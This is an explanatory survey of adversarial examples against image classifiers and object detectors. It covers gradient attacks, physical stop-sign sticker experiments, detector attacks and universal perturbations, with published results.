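# Adversarial Examples as Probes of Systematic Failures in Trained Classifiers

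## Adversarial examples and how they are used to study a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a trained model misclassifies it, while a person would still classify it correctly. In a well-known case, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A road-sign model classified it as a Speed Limit 45 sign, though a driver would have seen a stop sign with some graffiti.

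Attackers can use adversarial examples to cause harm. Researchers also use them as probes to learn about a model. An attacker only needs the model to misclassify one road sign, while a researcher wants to know whether the error is specific to that sign or comes from something the model does in general, and how much it matters on ordinary roads.

### What a classifier learns and what test accuracy hides

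A classifier is a trained model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so a 32 by 32 pixel image has 3,072 and a 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for each class, usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and outputs the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which a training algorithm adjusts, using examples with known labels, to reduce a quantity called the loss. The loss is large when the correct class gets a low probability. A common loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.1 when the correct class gets 90% and 4.6 when it gets 1%.

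Training therefore produces a rule that covers every possible input, including the vast majority that nobody has ever photographed. The examples constrain this rule only at the inputs they include, and training does not require the model to rely on the patterns a person would use.

Developers usually judge a trained classifier by its test accuracy, the share of correct answers on labelled inputs kept out of training. Eykholt and colleagues' two road-sign classifiers scored 91% and 95.7%, so neither was a bad model by this measure. But test accuracy is an average, and it covers only the inputs that someone collected.

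In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, was 0.87. A radiologist reviewed the errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected patients already under treatment and hid the model's weaker performance on untreated cases, which are the life-threatening ones.

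An error like this, which recurs across many inputs for a common reason, is a systematic failure. Finding one is partly luck, because somebody has to notice the pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic method, which grouped the X-rays by the model's internal features and compared error rates between groups. It worked for the chest drains, which appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group. The same method separated almost nothing on a set of bone X-rays. According to *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), standard practice is still to split the test set by recorded facts such as a patient's age and sex, which would miss chest drains unless someone had recorded them. This gap is much of the appeal of adversarial probing, which can search for failures without waiting for them to turn up in a test set.

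### The formal definition

Write x for the original input, y for its correct class, f for the classifier and δ (delta) for the perturbation, the change made to x. The altered input x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The bars stand for the size of the perturbation, and ε (epsilon) is the maximum size allowed. The most common measure of size for images is the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. Another is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses the usual setting for small colour images, an L∞ limit of 8/255. Image files typically store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets every value change by up to 8, which is hard to see.

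The limit ε is a rough stand-in for the requirement that a person would still judge the input correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that anyone who may change each pixel value by more than half its range can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. An error on that grey square is not evidence of a weakness in the classifier. The limit can also exclude changes that don't mislead people, such as stickers that alter a small part of the sign by far more than 8/255 but leave it easy to read.

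An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. The difference matters for probing because untargeted attacks can produce uninteresting mistakes. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, such attacks could make a model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore also targeted the class that the model rated least likely for each picture, which yields errors such as classifying a dog as an airplane.

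Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. Of this knowledge, only the parameters matter for the attacks below. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks range between these two cases. White-box access is a strong assumption about a real attacker, and NIST gives the worst case as the main reason to study it. Researchers who probe their own models already have this access. An attacker without it can build a perturbation on a different model, and the perturbation may also work on the target model, an effect known as transfer.

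### Using the gradient to find a perturbation

White-box attacks find adversarial examples using the gradient, which works better than trying random changes. The gradient is a list of how fast the loss would change if each number, such as a weight or an input value, moved a little. Training uses it to adjust the weights and lower the loss on fixed examples, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses it to adjust the input and raise the loss. Mądry and colleagues write the attacker's problem as finding the perturbation δ, within the limit, that maximises the loss on x + δ.

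Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest way to attempt this, the fast gradient sign method:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)).

Here L is the loss and ∇ₓ L is its gradient with respect to the input. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker needs only the signs because, if the loss were linear near x, each value would affect it separately, and with each change capped at ε, the loss would rise most when every value moved by the full ε. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With ε = 0.3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, this single step reduced the network's accuracy to 6.4%.

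The loss of a real network curves, so the direction that looked worst at x may no longer be worst a short distance away. Kurakin and colleagues therefore repeat the step:

x_(t+1) = clip(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x_t, y))).

The attacker takes small steps of size α, computes a fresh gradient for each step, and clips any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. In their experiments, α was one unit on the 0–255 scale, and their rule for the number of steps gives ten when ε is 8. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong class and takes steps to decrease it instead of increasing it. Projected gradient descent, the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard, starts from a random point within the limit.

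Testing a classifier with only the one-step attack can overstate its resistance. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks had 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack and to 45.8%, about ten points lower, under a twenty-step attack.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a set size. Testers cannot try every perturbation, so they run strong attacks and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. As Salvatore and colleagues note, the result is an upper bound, since a better attack might succeed where the known ones failed. Some evidence suggests that the bound is often close to the true value. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each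 of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, although they concede that isolated points with higher loss could exist. This uncertainty hardly matters for ordinary models. In experiments by Salvatore and colleagues, a standard CIFAR-10 network had 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% robust accuracy.

### A worked example with a linear classifier

It may seem odd that changes too small to see can overturn a confident decision. Goodfellow and colleagues explain it with the simplest possible classifier, one that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results:

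score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

If the score is positive the model outputs one class, and if it is negative the other. Suppose an image has a positive score and an attacker may move each value by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one, each by the full ε. Every input value then pushes the score down by ε times the size of its weight, and the pushes add up:

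shift = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n,

where m is the mean absolute weight and n the number of input values. The cap on each value does not depend on n, but the shift grows in proportion to it.

The table uses ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) and a mean absolute weight of 0.01. It gives the worst-case shift for the two image sizes mentioned earlier and, for comparison, the typical shift (one standard deviation) when the signs of the changes are random and every weight has magnitude 0.01.

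| Input values | Worst-case shift | Typical shift with random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 150,528 | 47 | 0.12 |

Logistic regression is a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability, and a score of 3 gives a probability of about 95%. A downward shift of 0.96 reduces this to about 88%, so the classification is still correct, while a shift of 47 reduces it to practically zero. Random changes of the same size per pixel do almost nothing in either case, because their effects on the score mostly cancel. This example assumes that the mean weight stays fixed as the image grows, but a model with more inputs may well have smaller weights, and the shift would then grow more slowly.

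For logistic regression, the fast gradient sign method finds the exact worst perturbation within the limit ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. At ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate to 99%. The perturbation is just the pattern of signs of the model's weights, and people see no obvious connection between it and the difference between a 3 and a 7.

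The formula for the perturbation contains w but not x, so in a linear model the same change is the worst one for every 3, and its reverse is the worst one for every 7. An attacker therefore needs to find it only once. Deep networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about how far this argument applies to them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that fast-gradient directions pass through more non-linearity than random directions do, which contradicts the assumption that the network behaves linearly around the input. Still, deep networks also have single perturbations that work on most inputs.

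### Origins

The idea of adversarial examples is older than deep learning. NIST traces early instances to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups, one led by Battista Biggio and the other by Christian Szegedy, independently used gradients to build adversarial examples for neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Their setup differs slightly from the definition above because they didn't fix ε and instead looked for the smallest perturbation that would give an image a chosen wrong label. They found a hard-to-see perturbation for every sample they tried, on every network, and made one image network label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich".

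Szegedy and colleagues strengthened the result by comparing adversarial changes with random noise. When they added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, a classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues published the linear argument and the fast method. They also judged the models more harshly, writing that those that do well on test data had built "a Potemkin village" that works on natural inputs but fails on others.

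### Local and global explanation

That verdict is about whole models, and the evidence for it consists of individual altered images. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) uses the term "global" for explanations of a model and its logic as a whole, and "local" for explanations of an individual decision, such as why the model classified an example as a car. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) extends local explanations to a group of nearby instances.

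By these definitions a single adversarial example is local, because it concerns x and the inputs within ε of x. The search that Szegedy and colleagues ran resembles the counterfactual explanation, which Carrillo and colleagues list as a local method. A counterfactual explanation looks for the smallest change to an input that would change the output. A bank might use one to tell a rejected applicant what would have to be different. The main difference is that a counterfactual is supposed to be a change that ought to affect the output, such as a higher income, while an adversarial perturbation ought not to affect it.

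Carrillo and colleagues also hold that knowledge about single instances can be combined into knowledge about groups of instances, and eventually about the whole model. This is easiest for a linear classifier, where one perturbation reveals the sign of every weight. It is harder for a deep network, where a thousand adversarial examples may provide only a thousand separate facts about the network's behavior near particular inputs.

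### Existence, recurrence and frequency

Readers can take a report of a successful attack as showing whether a failure exists, whether it recurs, and how common it is in normal use. Each question needs its own kind of evidence.

A single adversarial example shows that a classifier has a failure, provided that a person confirms that the altered input still belongs to its original class. Showing that no failure exists is much harder. Kurakin and colleagues stress that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification, so an attack may fail as easily because the search was weak as because the model is sound.

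A failure is systematic if it recurs across many inputs for a common reason, and counting successful attacks does not establish this. A robust accuracy of 0% means that the attack succeeded on every test image the model had classified correctly, but it could have used a different perturbation each time. Holding the perturbation fixed and varying something else gives better evidence. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two disjoint halves and trained networks on each. Perturbations made for a network trained on one half caused an error rate of only 5.9% in a network trained on the other. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations by more than half, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. The perturbations were evidently not entirely specific to one network or one set of images, though the effect was weak at their original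 size.

Adversarial examples are least useful for estimating how often a classifier errs when nobody is searching for errors, because a gradient search picks out the most damaging input it can find. In one experiment, perturbations made for a particular network caused it to misclassify every image, while random noise of about the same size caused errors on 2.2% to 2.6% of images, compared with roughly 2% on clean ones. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial inputs are extremely improbable yet lie close to almost every ordinary input, but said they did not know how often such inputs appear. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the errors occupy broad, continuous regions rather than the tiny pockets described in the earlier account, but they also thought these inputs were unlikely to occur naturally.

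The frequency of the chest-drain failure, by contrast, can be measured on the test set, where one pneumothorax case in five had no drain. The attacks described here would probably miss this failure. Removing a drain from an X-ray changes some pixels by far more than 8/255, so a search confined to that limit would never include that change.

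## Experiments with altered road signs

A limit such as ε = 8/255 suits digital images but is of little use on a real road sign. Printing errors and camera noise can wipe out changes that small, and an attacker at the roadside cannot edit the background or the camera's output. The road-sign experiments therefore allow large, visible changes, but these must stay on the sign and leave it recognisable to a driver.

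The perturbation in these experiments must also work on more than one image. A car approaching a sign photographs it many times, from different distances and angles, and each photograph is a separate input to the classifier. A sticker that causes the same error in most of them is evidence of a recurring failure, at least across views of one object.

### Early printed perturbations and changes of view

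Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that some adversarial images still work when printed and photographed, but they took their photographs from roughly straight ahead. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, asked whether such images would still work from a moving car, where the view keeps changing.

Researchers perturbed images of stop signs with three standard methods. One of these, the fast gradient sign method, was allowed to change pixel values by up to 51 on the 0–255 scale. They printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered comparable to viewing a full-size sign from a few metres. Their main target was YOLO, a widely used network that finds and labels objects in a scene. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected the sign in 29% of photographs of prints perturbed with the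 iterative method, compared with 65% for unaltered prints. At 1.5 metres the attack had almost no effect, with detection rates of 27% for perturbed prints and 28% for unaltered ones.

The comparison at 1.5 metres is weaker evidence than it appears, because YOLO also missed most of the unaltered prints at that distance. Some perturbations did more harm at the greater distance. Those made with the fast method for a sign classifier reduced detection to 70% of its normal rate at 0.5 metres and to 23% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues concluded that a perturbation works best at a particular distance and loses effect at others. They also drove towards printed signs with a camera on the windscreen, and the only clear error they describe is a perturbed sign that YOLO labelled a sports ball for two frames. They argued that a car's control system could take a majority vote over recent frames and still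 recognise the stop sign.

None of the three methods accounted for viewing distance, so the test could not rule out a perturbation designed to survive changes of view. Lu and colleagues raised this possibility themselves and wrote that if someone could build an example that worked under most viewing conditions, it should reveal a good deal about how deep networks represent patterns.

### Expectation over transformation

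Two other groups published methods for building such examples in the same year. The more general one is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. An ordinary attack searches for an image that the model misclassifies exactly as it stands. This method searches for an image that the model misclassifies on average, after random changes of the kind that a camera or a new viewpoint introduces:

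maximise over x′:  E_t[ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] − λ · E_t[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ].

Here x′ is the altered image and y* is the wrong class the attacker wants. The letter t stands for a random transformation, such as a rotation, from a range the attacker chooses, and E_t is the average over that range. The first term is large when the model gives y* a high probability after most transformations. In the second term, d measures how different the altered and original images look after the same transformation, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

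The attacker cannot compute these averages exactly, so at each gradient step they randomly sample new transformations and follow the average gradient. Changes that help the attack from most angles accumulate, while those that help from one angle but hurt from another tend to cancel out.

For flat images, Athalye and colleagues used rescaling, rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, shifts, noise and changes in brightness. They took 1,000 ImageNet pictures, chose a random target class for each, and tested each altered picture under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, a standard ImageNet classifier output the target class 96.4% of the time.

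The method also works for solid objects. For a given pose, each pixel in a computer rendering is a weighted sum of the colours on the object's surface plus a constant, so the attacker can compute how every surface colour affects the loss. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as "rifle" and a baseball designed to be classified as "espresso", then photographed each object 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier output "rifle" for 82 of the turtle photographs, another wrong class for 16, and a kind of turtle for two. It output "espresso" for 59 of the baseball photographs, another wrong class for 31, and the correct class for 10. It classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

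A wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, and the perturbation is not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range. The turtle's simulated views covered every rotation, but the camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3 units, so the experiment is better evidence of robustness to changes in angle than to changes in distance.

### Making the stop-sign stickers

Eykholt and colleagues developed their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, at about the same time. It also averages over views, but it uses real photographs as well as simulated changes, because simulation can miss physical effects. They first photographed signs at various distances and angles and in different light. They then varied these images further with random crops, brightness changes and spatial distortions, and looked for a single perturbation δ that would work on all of them:

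minimise over δ:  λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E_i[ L(x_i + T_i(M·δ), y*) ].

- M is the mask, a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the input. Multiplying δ by M removes every change outside the ones, which the attacker arranges in the shape of stickers.
- λ‖M·δ‖ₚ is a penalty on the size of the perturbation. The letter p indicates which norm measures the size, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.
- NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot produce. For each colour in the perturbation, it multiplies together the distances between that colour and every printable colour. The product is zero if the colour matches a printable one and large if it is far from all of them. The score is the sum of these products.
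- The last term is the average loss over the photographs x_i, computed for the target class y*, such as Speed Limit 45. Minimising it makes that class more probable across the whole set. T_i fits the perturbation to each photograph, so if the sign appears rotated, the stickers rotate with it.

The position of the mask affected how well the attack worked. To choose it, the researchers first ran the optimisation with a mask covering the whole sign and an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute changes, which tends to concentrate a perturbation in a few places. They put sticker shapes in those places and ran the optimisation again with an L2 penalty. Then they printed the result, cut out the stickers and fixed them to a real stop sign. The shapes imitate graffiti, which people expect to see on signs and mostly ignore.

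The preliminary run is itself a useful probe because it roughly maps where changes to a sign affect the classifier most. Eykholt and colleagues hypothesize that objects have strong and weak physical features for a classifier.

### Results on two sign classifiers

The targets were the two road-sign classifiers mentioned earlier, both small networks that the researchers trained themselves. LISA-CNN, which had 91% test accuracy, has three convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns in the image, and one other layer. It distinguishes the 17 most common signs in a US dataset. The researchers trained GTSRB-CNN on a German dataset after replacing its stop signs with American ones. It correctly classified 99.4% of 181 stop-sign photographs they took.

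In the stationary tests, a camera photographed each sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. All positions beyond 20 feet were directly in front of the sign. An attack counted as successful only if the network assigned the altered sign to the chosen target class and classified the unaltered sign correctly from the same position. For the drive-by tests, the researchers filmed from a car that started about 250 feet away and travelled at up to 20 mph, and they had the network classify every tenth frame.

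| Alteration | Network | Target class | Stationary success | Drive-by success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-style lettering on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
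| Poster altering the arrow of a right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | – |

Some of the attacks succeeded only narrowly. With the black and white stickers, LISA-CNN's probability for Speed Limit 45 ranged from 37% to 79%, and from 5 feet at 45 degrees the correct class had a probability of 31%. An attack could also fail at an angle between two where it worked. From 10 feet, GTSRB-CNN output Speed Limit 80 when the camera was straight ahead or at 30 degrees, but at 15 degrees it output Stop with 75% confidence.

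The results in the table also depend on cropping, because Eykholt and colleagues cropped every image by hand to match the clean images used in the optimisation. When they tested the black and white stickers again with partly random crops, the average targeted success rate was 70% for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN still misclassified the sign in 90% of cases, and GTSRB-CNN in 100%. Cropping thus affected which wrong sign the networks output more than whether they recognised the stop sign.

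### Classifiers and detectors

A second objection concerned this cropping. A classifier assigns one class to a whole image, so the sign must first be found and cropped, and a car's camera rarely produces an image that is mostly road sign. A car therefore needs a detector, which takes the full scene and outputs boxes around the objects, each with a label and a confidence score. Faster R-CNN, a common detector, first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each region. YOLO divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes and labels for all the cells in one pass.

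In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran both detectors on the photographs and videos from the sticker experiments. The detectors found every altered stop sign in the published photographs. In the videos, they detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

Lu and colleagues thought the cropping might explain much of the original result. Cutting tightly around a sign and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and slant, so a perturbation that seems to survive changes of view may have been tested on very little change. A detector's boxes are less exact, and the pattern appears in different positions within them. Detectors can also draw on the sign's surroundings, and YOLO bases each prediction on at least 64 by 64 pixels, so an attacker may have to alter more pixels. Lu and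 colleagues also saw no good reason why the network's errors should line up with changes in distance and angle, as they would have to for one pattern to work from many viewpoints, and they considered close cropping the simpler explanation.

In this experiment, the stickers did not transfer to two detectors they had not been designed to fool. The result leaves open whether detectors can resist stickers designed to fool them, and Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet demonstrated such an attack. Cropping also does not explain the 3D-printed turtle, because a crop cannot undo a rotation that brings a different part of the surface into view.

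### Physical attacks on detectors

Evidence that detectors were vulnerable followed within months. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, December 2017) described a short video in which YOLO detected a stop sign with stickers on it only when the camera was close.

The sceptics Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) published their own attack the same month, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They optimised patterns against Faster R-CNN over frames from several videos and digitally inserted them into other videos. In 25 frames not used in the optimisation, the detector found the stop sign zero times with one pattern and once with another. When these two patterns were printed, however, Faster R-CNN detected them about as often as a real sign nearby. Of the printed patterns, only the third, which was far more drastic, had a clear effect.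 The detector found that sign in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for the real one. Confining the changes to a small region of a sign, as a sticker does, rarely worked.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues then described their revised method in full in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). YOLO v2 predicts five boxes for each of 361 grid cells, and the attack fails if any of these 1,805 boxes yields a stop sign. The researchers therefore minimised the highest stop-sign probability in any box. Their first perturbations stopped working when the sign moved within the image, so they placed and rotated it at random during the optimisation. They also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, which produced smoother patterns that remained effective at greater distances.

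The researchers filmed the altered signs from 30 feet away until the signs left the camera's view. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector found no stop sign.

| Detector and setting | Poster over the whole sign | Two rectangular stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

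The researchers optimised the attack against YOLO v2 alone, so the Faster R-CNN figures measure how well it transferred to another detector. Transfer was much weaker outdoors. The percentages count every miss, including any frames in which the detector would have missed an unaltered sign.

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, used a better control by placing a real stop sign beside each altered one. They adapted expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN and printed whole stop signs with the red area changed but the white lettering intact. In a car park, they drove towards each pair of signs from about 200 feet away, at 5 to 15 mph. Across three videos totalling 1,217 frames, the detector found the real sign in every frame and identified an altered sign as a stop sign in only one. The altered signs were conspicuous, and Chen and colleagues thought that a person would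 probably notice the changes but still recognise a stop sign.

These results disproved the claim that no physical attack on detectors existed. They also weakened the argument about voting, since a majority vote does not help if most frames are wrong. Eykholt and colleagues tested the detector in isolation, so they did not establish whether the attack would defeat a complete control system and make a car drive past the sign. Tests on commercial cars address that question more directly.

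### What the trials reveal about a network

The stickers caused the same wrong output from many camera positions, so the weakness they exposed is broader than an error on one photograph. The held-out video frames are especially good evidence of this, because the optimisation had not used them. The success rates come from a deliberate search, so they do not measure how often the weakness matters in ordinary driving, but they do show that such a pattern can fool the network.

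Random stickers would be unlikely to make LISA-CNN output Speed Limit 45, a class the attackers had picked beforehand, from all 15 positions. Chen and colleagues also show four unusual stop signs from ordinary photographs, including ones with graffiti or stickers. The detector found all four, with confidences between 64% and 99%, but the sample is small and hand-picked.

Patterns that survive changes of view may also work differently from small digital perturbations. Lu and colleagues removed fine detail from their altered images by halving the resolution and then enlarging them again. Faster R-CNN then found the stop sign in all ten images whose perturbation was made for that image alone. For the two patterns optimised over many views, it found the sign in only 8 and 18 of 110 images. Lu and colleagues suggest that tiny perturbations work by adding up many small numerical effects, roughly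 as in the earlier linear example, while the larger ones work because the network responds to them as recognisable patterns.

The classifier's errors on the turtle and the baseball fit this idea. When it did not label the turtle "rifle", its most common answers were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and it often labeled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". The perturbations seem to have introduced features that the network associates with guns or coffee. There would be little reason to expect such related classes if they had merely pushed each image across the nearest decision boundary.

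The weakness can nevertheless be specific to one network. Chen and colleagues ran their indoor photographs through several other detectors trained on the same kinds of objects. With the sign from their untargeted attack, the original detector found a stop sign in 5 of 15 photographs, while six others found one in all 15. The sign designed to look like a person to the model transferred unevenly, with one detector finding a stop sign in a single photograph and another in all 15. The trials also concentrated on stop signs. Eykholt and colleagues had to compute a separate perturbation for the right-turn sign, so the results with stop-sign stickers alone do not establish how LISA-CNN handles its other 16 classes.

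### Laboratory studies from 2025 and 2026

The 2017 method can still affect newer networks. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) made sticker attacks against fixed LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN models and tested them on four more recent architectures. The newer networks each classified at least 96% of clean benchmark images correctly, but between 44% and 67% of the attacked ones. In a physical test, the researchers attached two printed bars to a real Speed Limit 35 sign, covering about 19% of its surface, and photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. The four networks classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and in 12 of 16 after a form of training that also uses written descriptions of the signs. Sixteen cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the transfer on the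 benchmark images suggests that these classifiers share some weaknesses.

Other physical trials found limits of such attacks. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a test vehicle approaching a stop sign printed with an adversarial pattern made using the ShapeShifter method. The attack defeated the object detector at 25 and 20 metres, but a segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel, still found the sign at both distances. The researchers had optimised the pattern only against the detector.

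Differences between simulation and reality can also make an attack fail. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) tested an attack that placed an infrared display in front of real signs. One of the networks tested, a ResNet-50, still classified every photograph of the stop sign correctly, with an average confidence of 97.9%. The paper attributes such failed attacks largely to the red of the real sign, which reflections and the camera's colour correction made different from the red in the simulation.

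*RACF* (2026) also tests whether a few correct frames are enough, using a small autonomous car that brakes after accumulating enough stop-sign detections. When a patch covered 30% or 60% of the sign, the detector still found the sign intermittently, and the car braked every time. The attack became effective when the patch covered at least 90%, but at that point a person could barely see the sign either, so the result hardly counts as an adversarial example. The experiment supports the early argument that combining frames can protect a car, but the protection depends on the braking rule. A rule that required detections in a majority of frames could have failed with a smaller patch.

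A patch over the digits of a speed limit sign is easy for drivers to notice, so Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, placed their patches only along the sign's edges. They reported success rates of up to 90%. A sign's exact meaning usually depends on the digits or symbol in the middle, so the networks apparently give the edges more weight than a driver would when telling signs apart.

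The small central symbol also makes it hard to prove that a classifier is safe. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) examines PatchCleanser, a method that covers parts of an image with one and then two masks. If the classifier outputs the correct class under every pair of masks, this proves that no patch of a given size can change the result. With normally trained networks, the method could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of German sign images, because a mask large enough to hide a patch may also hide the symbol. This certified share is a lower bound on robustness. The upper bound, accuracy under actual adversarial patches, was much higher, at 72.8% to 74.6%. Training on masked images raised the certified share to 53.5–60.0% and accuracy under actual patches to 80.9–85.7%.

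Most of these attacks still required a new design for each type of sign. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) avoids this by placing plain black or white stickers in the same position on every street sign.

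## Perturbations that work on any input, and the sense in which they are global

A universal perturbation is a single fixed change that causes errors on most inputs, including ones not used to design it. It extends the idea of putting the same stickers on every sign to inputs in general. Researchers have found universal perturbations for photographs and for text, and several argue that these perturbations reveal how a model behaves as a whole.

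### Optimising for one input or for many

A targeted attack on a single image x minimises the loss L for the wrong class y*. A universal attack uses one δ to minimise the average of this loss over a whole set of images:

one input:  minimise over δ:  L(x + δ, y*),  with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

many inputs:  minimise over δ:  E_x[ L(x + δ, y*) ],  with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

E_x is the average over images drawn from the set. The attacks on the turtle and the stop sign also minimised an average, but over views of one object. When the average covers different objects, δ cannot be tailored to the details of any one of them.

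Once an attacker has a universal perturbation, attacking a new image takes a single addition and no access to the model. Researchers also gain a better test, because they can compute δ on one set of images and measure its effect on another, just as they measure a classifier's accuracy on inputs kept out of training. But the average effect can hide an entire group of inputs on which the perturbation fails, just as the X-ray model's overall score hid its weakness on untreated patients.

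### Universal perturbations of photographs

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that leading image classifiers of the time had such perturbations. They did not choose a target class. They looked for a δ that stayed within the limit and satisfied

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

for at least a chosen share of images. They call the share of images whose label changes the fooling rate. It differs slightly from an error rate, because it compares the new label with the model's previous output and not with the correct class.

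Their algorithm starts with δ = 0 and builds it up one image at a time:

1. Add the current δ to the next image. If the label has already changed, move on.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that carries the altered image across the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's output switches from one class to another.
3. Add this change to δ, and shrink the result back to the limit if it has become too large.
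4. Go through the images repeatedly until the fooling rate reaches the target.

The researchers ran the algorithm on 10,000 ImageNet training images, letting each pixel value change by up to 10 on the 0–255 scale, and tested the resulting perturbation, δ, on 50,000 other images. Across six networks, the fooling rates on the new images ranged from 77.8% to 93.7%, all within about two percentage points of the rates on the images used to build δ. A perturbation built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30% of the labels given by GoogLeNet, one of the six networks.

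A universal perturbation changed 85% of the CaffeNet network's predicted labels, while random perturbations with the same L2 norm changed only 10%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also recorded, for each class, the label that GoogLeNet gave to most of the class's images after they were altered. For most classes, this was one of a few "dominant labels", although nobody had chosen these labels as targets. The researchers suggest that the dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

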